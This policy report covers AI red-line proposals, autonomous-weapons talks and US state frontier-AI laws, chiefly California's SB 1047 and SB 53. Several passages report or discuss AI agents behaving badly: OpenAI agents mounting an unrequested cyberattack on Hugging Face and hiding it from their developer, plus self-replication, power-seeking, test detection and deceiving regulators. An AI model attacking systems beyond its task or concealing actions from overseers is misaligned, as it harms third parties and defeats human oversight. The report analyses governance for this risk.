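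In Vermont, H.792 would treat some AI systems as products but make developers liable for failing to use reasonable care, according to BillTrack50's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 also used that standard. For state legislators who find the ARCH Act too severe, the Future of Life Institute offers a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would establish that frontier models are products but still require victims to prove a defect. Either model bill may find more sponsors in 2027, since Democrats won full control of six more states in November and Lau and colleagues think states may act on AI before Congress does.

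## International red lines

A red line would forbid a risky act outright, whereas strict liability would let a developer take the risk as long as it paid for any damage. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five international red lines for AI in March 2024, and in September 2025 a larger campaign asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. As of 4 December 2026, governments had reached no general agreement and did not appear to have started formal negotiations on one. They had made more progress on autonomous weapons, but had only agreed to spend two more years drafting.

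### Four tests for a red line

A slogan such as "no AI mass surveillance" gives a regulator nothing to enforce. An enforceable red line needs four things:

- a defined act, so that people can tell what the rule forbids
- an observable sign that someone has broken the rule
- a body that decides whether they have
- a consequence if they have

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests a way to define the act a red line prohibits. Policymakers first describe what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then work through the cases in between until little ambiguity remains. The article also distinguishes bans on uses, which apply to people, from bans on behaviours, which apply to a system's design. Under a ban on use, a city could own software capable of tracking everyone but not be allowed to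 use it that way. If a behaviour is banned, the system must refuse even when its user tells it to go ahead.

The table gives a plausible rule of each kind.

| Test | Use: mass surveillance | Behaviour: self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| Defined act | A public authority uses live facial recognition to track people in public without a court order | An AI system copies itself to another computer without a named person's approval |
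| Sign of a breach | Search logs, camera records and purchase contracts | A copy on a machine that nobody approved, or an attempt to make one during a test |
| Body that decides | A court or data protection authority | A regulator with access to the developer's systems |
| Consequence | The authority must switch off the system and delete the data | The developer must withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem |

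The surveillance rule fails mainly on the third test. A government that wants to watch its citizens usually controls the logs, can cite national security to withhold them, and may appoint the people who judge it. An independent court could enforce the rule within its own country, but no international body can inspect a country's police. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring. The recommendation is not binding and provides for no inspectors or penalties.

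Suppliers sometimes enforce red lines themselves. According to the website of the 2025 campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million US defence contract. The company risked losing the business by refusing.

Copying is easier to define than surveillance because it involves identifiable actions, but compliance with a rule against it is hard to prove. By the time a regulator recognised an unapproved copy, it might be out of anyone's control, so the developer would have to show before release that its model will not replicate. A model that never copies itself during testing may still do so later, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested or if a user finds a way around its safeguards. The OECD article says that developers "probably" cannot prove that many current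 language models will stay within such a line.

A regulator could then accept imperfect test results, which would make the line a limit on the probability of a breach, or insist on strong proof, which might keep most current language models off the market. The article argues for strong proof and compares it with nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate very low failure rates before they start a reactor. The comparison is fair on who should bear the burden of proof, but engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands language models. A strict rule against self-replication could therefore be almost as demanding as a pause, even though it sounds much narrower.

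Other behaviours are hard even to define. The article suggests that "power-seeking", for example, might mean taking an action that makes the system substantially better at achieving goals in future. An assistant that installs useful software could fit that description. The article proposes adding a list of special cases, which would help, but the list could get long.

### The scientists' statements

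The five red lines came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell began in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing, the participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its terms no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps
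- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The last red line protects the tests that the other four depend on. The first is much broader than the rule in the table. It covers what a system can do as well as what it does, and "copy or improve" includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. AI companies already use models to help build better ones. They could say that a human approved the work, but the statement does not specify whether one approval can cover a whole research programme.

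The statement also recommended ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard, similar to the trade pressure in Trager's design for an AI agency. The Beijing proposal therefore addressed all four tests, but only roughly, because nobody had set up the auditor.

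In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, which brought them at least close to the fourth line. They crossed it if the damage was equivalent to a serious financial loss, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether it was.

The Beijing participants presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is a friendly account of a private meeting, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit China to anything. A third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines like the Beijing ones, and an international body would set standards for checking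 this. The scientists called for red lines again in Shanghai in July 2025.

The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, dealt with more immediate dangers. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. The priorities in this account are protecting infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and improving evaluations. A country can begin these defensive measures without a treaty.

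### The Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, both nonprofits, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at first, and over 300 people and 90 organisations had signed by mid-2026. Signatories included 11 former heads of state and ministers, Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed.

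The campaign offered examples of possible red lines without endorsing any. Its prohibited uses included:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- deceiving people into thinking that they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material
- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion

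Its examples of prohibited behaviour included self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. They also included a "termination principle", which would ban the development of any system that humans cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

The organisers left the choice of red lines to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". At the launch, CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that countries which cannot agree on what they want from AI should at least agree on what it must never do, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). Leaving the list open made it easier for people who disagree to support the same text. PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier AI development, could sign alongside senior staff at the companies doing it. The open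 list also avoided presenting governments with a finished treaty they had no part in writing.

The call contained nothing that a government could adopt, even one that agreed with all of it. The signatures are also weak evidence of support for any particular prohibition, since a signatory might care only about children's safety or only about loss of control. The text contains no definitions, which postponed the disagreements most likely to prevent an agreement.

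The deadline is also ambiguous. The signatories asked for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the campaign's suggested timetable has governments only starting treaty negotiations by then, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states. Starting negotiations by that date was far more realistic, but it would still leave governments years from the agreement the signatories had asked for.

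The organisers then tried to narrow the list. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries discussed possible lines at a closed session in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could put red lines into procurement contracts and rules for particular industries, or adapt model laws. For chemical and biological weapons, several participants wanted to extend existing treaties through court rulings, because new ones might be weaker. This is sensible advice, but it came only ten weeks after the campaign asked for an international agreement within 15 months.

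Many participants also warned that red lines could become symbolic without technical verification. They doubted, for example, that an inspector could distinguish a human who really controls a weapon from one who approves whatever the machine recommends. Another suggestion was for regulators to hold companies to their own safety policies, including Anthropic's. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the same month that The Future Society published the report.

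The campaign says the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each of its workshops, and treats this as a sign of possible agreement. The evidence is weaker than the campaign suggests, because the organisers had invited the participants to discuss red lines and had already published examples in most of those areas. It is also much easier to agree on an area of risk than on a specific rule.

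In September 2026 the two organisers and another nonprofit, AI Safety Connect, finally chose one limit to emphasise. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. A specific request is easier for governments to act on, but the experts in London had identified this line as especially hard to draw. AI already contributes to its own development, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

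### What governments did in 2026

The campaign had hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. It held a workshop during the summit, but its later progress account does not mention an endorsement. It also wanted the UN's July dialogue in Geneva to produce a list of verifiable lines, although that forum cannot make binding decisions. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, promoted red lines and independent verification in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), although only states can agree to red lines.

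The Paris Call that Macron announced on 9 November came closer to one of the campaign's examples. Developers promised to disclose known risks, provide ways to shut down their models, and evaluate them for misuse and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The shutdown promise resembles the termination principle. But the French announcement included no timetable or penalties, so a company could break the promise without formal consequence. CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). CeSIA had helped organise the Global Call and so had reason to welcome a partial success, which gives its criticism more weight.

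Participants at the Barbados summit two weeks later urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. Guterres asked there for a framework within a year, which would allow work to continue until November 2027. The last major meeting on the campaign's calendar before its own deadline was the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which the United States was due to host. Trump had already rejected global control of AI.

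### Autonomous weapons

Governments have worked longest on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly whom it will strike or when. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so soldiers must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions.

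The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The experts reached consensus on these elements but did not settle whether the agreement should be legally binding. Guterres wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, which was also the Global Call's deadline.

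Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed binding negotiations on autonomous weapons at a review conference in Geneva in November, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, which gives experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

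Sources disagree on whether countries have agreed to formal negotiations on autonomous weapons. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to open formal negotiations, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that they had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Both descriptions are defensible because the countries will draft a text but have not promised to be bound by it.

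The convention's decisions require consensus, and ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). So a large majority could try to write a treaty outside the convention. The Global Call cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that smaller countries can do this without the largest military powers. That precedent is less useful for frontier models, most of which come from the United States and China, than for weapons, which many countries buy and use.

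### Prohibitions that already exist

The EU has the strongest set of existing red lines. Article 5 of its AI Act bans public social scoring, subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and some uses of real-time biometric identification. It passes all four tests within the EU, since it defines the practices, has national authorities enforce the bans and allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It passes partly because it is narrow. The ban on biometric identification has exceptions for the police, the Act does not apply to national security, and Article 5 does not cover self-replication or loss of control.

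Article 5 of the EU's AI Act did not result from the Global Call or the scientists' meeting in Beijing. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU had largely settled the text by the time the scientists met. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before the Global Call campaign began.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This set a clear line between the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, but it was a political statement with no inspections, no body to judge breaches and no penalties. A foreign government could hardly check how much an American or Chinese commander relies on an AI system's advice. The campaign for international red lines describes its nuclear example as a principle the two countries have already agreed, but that example also covers other critical command decisions,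 which the 2024 statement does not.

The nuclear statement came eight months after the Beijing meeting and ten months before the Global Call. The scientists who met in Beijing could have had some influence on it, but nuclear command was not among their five red lines. The campaign fairly describes both the EU's bans and the nuclear statement as precedents to build on.

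## How strong proposals were enacted in weaker form

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill similar to the international red lines that governments have not agreed on. It would have made it illegal to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 lets a large developer decide how to manage catastrophic risks, as long as it publishes its plan and follows it.

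### How to measure dilution

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines the hardest kind of law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party interprets and enforces. States, companies and activists often prefer something softer. The paper is about international agreements, but its three dimensions (obligation, precision and delegation to a third party) also help in comparing state laws, since two binding statutes can require very different things.

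- Obligation is how firmly the law binds a developer. A ban on releasing dangerous models is firmer than a duty to explain how the company decides what to release.
- Precision is how easily the developer can tell what it has to do.
- Delegation is how much power someone outside the company has to check and enforce the rule.

Scope needs adding to these, because lawmakers can leave a duty as strict as ever and apply it to fewer companies, models or events.

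Like SB 1047, SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents to a state office by a fixed deadline, so the two bills are similar in obligation, precision and delegation. But SB 53 covers a narrower set of incidents. SB 1047 counted events that only increased the risk of a disaster, such as a theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

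SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, the best argument for reporting it is that the agents tried to hide what they were doing, because the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But such deception is reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

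### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

An early version of SB 1047 would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill that reached Newsom instead had a Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations and guidance but would not have licensed individual models.

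The table compares that final version (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) with the signed law (reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess each model before use or release, and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish summaries of the assessments that the company's own plan requires |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, unless the company's plan contains one |
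| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt |
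| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Regulator | A nine-member board that approves audit rules, guidance and compute thresholds | No new regulator; existing offices collect reports and recommend changes |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
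| Enforcement after harm | The percentage penalties, plus damages and court orders | No separate provision; the same penalty applies whether or not anyone is hurt |

The largest loss was in what the law requires of developers. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care and forbidden a particular outcome, whereas SB 53 mostly makes a company follow a plan it designs itself. This is still stronger than a voluntary policy, because the Attorney General can sue a large developer that ignores its plan. But a company can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped a company from withdrawing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

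The maximum penalties under SB 53 are much lower than those proposed in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have applied to new models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it.

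SB 53 is stronger in one respect, though. The percentage penalties in SB 1047 applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer for a missing document or a misleading statement before anything goes wrong. Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

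SB 53 defines catastrophic harm slightly more precisely than SB 1047, which referred to "mass casualties" without a number. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition also covers fewer disasters, because the financial threshold in SB 1047 was $500 million. SB 53 also drops the rules requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

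By this report's definitions, California diluted incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It substituted a published plan for the ban on releasing dangerous models.

### Why California dropped so much

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 explain little of the weakening. He thought the bill too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper from the technology trade association CCIA. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* adds that he objected to regulating models by size, which would have placed heavy duties on large models even in harmless uses and exempted small models used for something dangerous.

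But SB 53 also applies to models above 10^26 operations, and its stricter duties depend on the developer's revenue. California therefore kept the feature Newsom had criticised and removed most of the duties attached to it. According to the wiki, he also preferred federal regulation. SB 53 partly accommodates this by allowing the state to let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports if it is at least roughly as strict.

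A better explanation is the expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify" without arguing for or against any bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to give lawmakers better evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose what they find, and the government checks their claims.

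This explains fairly well why the release ban, the prescribed testing and the board were dropped. If nobody yet knows which precautions work, a court will struggle to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and a new board will struggle to write good guidance. As with the Risk Evaluation Act, harmful models could arrive before the evidence is available.

The same reasoning does not explain the loss of audits, which are an obvious way to verify a company's claims. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement but must first discover that it is false. Without an auditor, the state depends heavily on whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects a narrower group of them. It does protect that group well in court. Once an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without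 the disclosure.

Harm-based enforcement was probably dropped for political reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes a general shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Legislators who had watched that bill fail had good reason to leave out the provisions that companies disliked most.

Nobody seems to have given a specific public reason for dropping the shutdown requirement. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists a "kill switch" among the provisions of earlier proposals that SB 53 omits. The requirement in SB 1047 was milder than that name suggests, because it covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, not those other people had downloaded.

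Advocacy groups accepted the narrower approach. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. The groups may have preferred this approach, or they may have thought it was the most that Newsom would sign.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Like SB 1047, that version would have prevented developers from releasing some models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the two states' approaches had differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York's rules close to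 California's.

The result is a transparency law that requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report critical incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. New York kept a few terms that are stricter than SB 53's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million, and the state can write further rules. But RAISE has no whistleblower protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

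The governor was the main obstacle to the stronger bill in both California and New York. Newsom vetoed a bill that both chambers had passed, and Hochul used the possibility of a veto to get a weaker one. Hochul could also point to a milder California law that the same companies would soon have to obey, which Newsom could not do in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the match between the two laws as an advantage because it avoids adding to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The match is convenient for companies and makes enforcement easier to compare, but New York achieved it by weakening its own bill.

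### Do weak laws become stronger?

People who want strong rules may still accept a weak law if they expect legislators to improve it later. The best evidence that this can happen is Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026. It builds on the California and New York laws and adds further requirements, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Illinois's most important addition is an independent audit, which California had failed to enact in 2024 and 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that Illinois also adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum penalty for repeated violations. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the three states' laws look intentionally coordinated, with California providing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Because the laws share definitions and core duties, Illinois could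 add an audit without reopening every argument about which models to cover.

So far, however, the improvement is mainly in delegation. None of the three states has enacted SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Illinois also has no system for licensing or supervising auditors, so a developer might choose a lenient auditor. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers in 2026 but instead directed a state commission to study the idea.

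A shared template can also weaken stronger bills, as it did in New York. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Bloomberg Government expects many states to adopt these frameworks wholesale. That would spread basic safety rules quickly, along with their omissions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument could justify requiring nothing beyond transparency for as long as AI keeps changing quickly.

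California has at least planned to review SB 53. By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of the incidents it reviews, in anonymised and aggregated form. But in November 2026 Singer and colleagues still listed stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents, both central to SB 1047, among the things California needed. They also listed a response to recursive self-improvement, which suggests that new risks may be appearing faster than the state can fill the old gaps.

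### Attention and federal pre-emption

Accepting a weak law could make a strong one less likely. Politicians might consider the problem solved, or the federal government might respond by overriding state law (pre-emption). The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says SB 53 immediately became "a top target in Washington".

It is hard to blame SB 53 for the federal campaign against state AI laws, because the campaign began before Newsom signed the bill. In July 2025, more than two months before the signing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption later tried to add it to the annual defence bill but withdrew it, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. By June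 2026 the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

The threat may still have had some effect. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell less, from 121 to 109. More of them concerned child safety and data centres, which the order had said should be left to the states. But he found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake, and the legislatures of ten states without a new law were still in session.

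Pre-emption is a poor argument for holding out for a stronger state law, because a president who objects to SB 53 would presumably object more to SB 1047. It is a better argument for working on federal legislation, which the state laws seem to have helped. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded FRONTIER, would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, but it would also have "nationalized" the states' approach, as Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) put it. It included an audit every six months, more than California or New York required.

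There is less evidence about political attention. Mondaq counts more than 1,500 AI bills before state legislatures in 2026, which does not suggest a loss of interest. But bill counts are a weak measure. Commonplace notes that only 136 of the 1,136 state AI bills proposed in 2025 became law, and 26 of those regulated private development or use. The federal proposals that followed SB 53, such as MONITOR and SAFE, were much stronger than SB 53, which is evidence against the idea that it satisfied everyone. However, the year's security incidents might have led to those proposals under almost any state law.

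### Whether a radical proposal helps a moderate one

A proposal that never becomes law could still be useful if it makes a milder one look reasonable. Social movement researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme methods or aims.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on the animal rights movement and a preregistered one on the climate movement. In both, people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. The increase came from the radical group's tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda.

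Later results are less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 485 participants about catering at a British university and one with 455 about fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the second. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by a team that also included Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protests made people identify less with a movement. The findings are compatible, because a moderate group can gain from comparison with radicals while the movement as a whole becomes less popular.

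In California, a controversial bill failed and a milder one passed a year later. Since Wiener wrote both, this looks more like a negotiator lowering a demand than one faction benefiting from another. The first bill, SB 1047, made radical demands, but its supporters pursued them through an ordinary legislature, and Simpson and colleagues found no benefit from that kind of radicalism. Their participants were also members of the public answering questions online, whereas Newsom had to deal with legislators, companies and a possible conflict with Washington.

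New York is a slightly better comparison, since Hochul could choose between her legislature's stronger bill and California's milder law. She chose terms close to California's. The stronger bill may have made those terms look moderate, but she also had a simpler reason to choose them, since companies were already preparing to comply with them.

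## How policy-process theories explain the outcomes

Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons for rejecting strong bills, but political scientists also have general theories about why governments take up some proposals and ignore others, including John Kingdon's multiple streams, Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalitions, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium, three of the best known. Federal control of model releases is a good case to apply them to. Senators wanted it in 2023 and had mostly given it up by 2025, yet it returned in 2026 under a president who opposed licensing.

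### Multiple streams

Kingdon's theory, published in 1984, assumes that officials are short of time, unsure what they want and able to see the same problem in several ways. It divides policymaking into three largely independent streams, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out. The political stream includes the public mood and other political conditions.

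A crisis or an election occasionally opens a policy window, a period when politicians are willing to act and someone can attach a proposal to a problem. Kingdon called the people who invest time and energy in this "policy entrepreneurs". They often need a proposal ready in advance, because attention soon moves elsewhere and most windows close before anyone has used them.

Kingdon's theory predicts that a measure will reach the agenda only when all three streams meet. That prediction would be doubtful if governments regularly took up measures that nobody had worked out beforehand, or took up measures when the politics were hostile. Kingdon was explaining which subjects officials take seriously, and other researchers later extended his theory to the decisions officials make. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a further step, in which a government chooses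 one idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy. Licensing was on the Senate's agenda by September 2023, so its failure to become law is not by itself evidence against Kingdon's theory.

### Advocacy coalitions

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed their theory in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. They argued that specialists in a particular subject and place, such as California water policy, do most of the policymaking. These officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and other specialists form coalitions with people who share their beliefs and try to turn those beliefs into law before their opponents enact their own.

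In their chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007), Paul Sabatier and Christopher Weible distinguish three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs concern general values, such as the proper role of government. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, and secondary beliefs concern details. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who disagree about whether to develop land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

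Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, list several predictions that researchers can test:

- On major controversies, allies and opponents stay much the same for about a decade.
- People give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in their policy core.
- A government will not significantly change the core of a programme while the coalition that created it remains in power, unless a higher level of government forces it to.

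Frequent changes of side or a major reversal by a coalition still in office would count against the theory. Earlier studies found both stable coalitions and defections.

Sabatier originally thought that major policy change required a shock from outside the group of specialists, such as a new governing party. The 2007 version of the theory also allows for shocks inside the group, negotiated agreements and learning. It fits more cases but is harder to disprove, since most large policy changes follow an event, a lesson or a negotiation. Weible and Nohrstedt add that none of these is enough by itself, and that the theory explains little about how a coalition takes advantage of one.

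### Punctuated equilibrium

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones ask how powerful industries lose control of policy. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be almost free, but two decades later they considered it dangerous. The industry gained the protection of sympathetic institutions while the public was enthusiastic, and lost much of it when public opinion changed.

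Their explanation depends on images and venues. An image is how people understand an issue, and public attention tends to settle on one at a time. A venue is an institution that can make decisions about the issue, such as a congressional committee or a state government. Different venues can accept different images, so a group that loses in one venue can try another. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* connects this with the limits of human decision-making and notes that the same institutions produce many small adjustments and a significant number of radical changes.

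Baumgartner and Jones studied eight American issues over the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse. They coded magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records and lists of interest groups, then compared these with data on the underlying problems. They mostly analyzed trends over time, which can show that attention rose before a policy changed but are weaker evidence that attention caused the change.

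Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts long periods of little policy change and short bursts of rapid change. Steady reform in proportion to the size of a problem would count against the theory, as would a lasting change in how an issue is understood and which institutions decide it, if policy stayed the same.

### The return of release control

The table sets out the main events in the case and the federal measures that came after each.

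| Date | Event | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interest in AI rises after the release of ChatGPT | A Senate licensing framework but no licensing bill; Biden's order on reporting |
| September 2024 to 2025 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and Trump rescinds Biden's order | A Senate bill with mandatory tests but no power to block a model that does badly |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos | In June, Trump's order on voluntary testing, the export-control letter and OpenAI's delayed launch |
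| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | The AI Kill Switch Act, then the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | The SAFE outline, work on a revised FRONTIER Act, and the MONITOR Act |

The Hugging Face breach cannot have caused the administration's first intervention, because Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic the month before the breach. It also did not inspire the FRONTIER Act, because the draft behind the act was already public in early June. The breach probably did help later proposals, such as the bill from Sanders and Casar, who cited it in their announcement.

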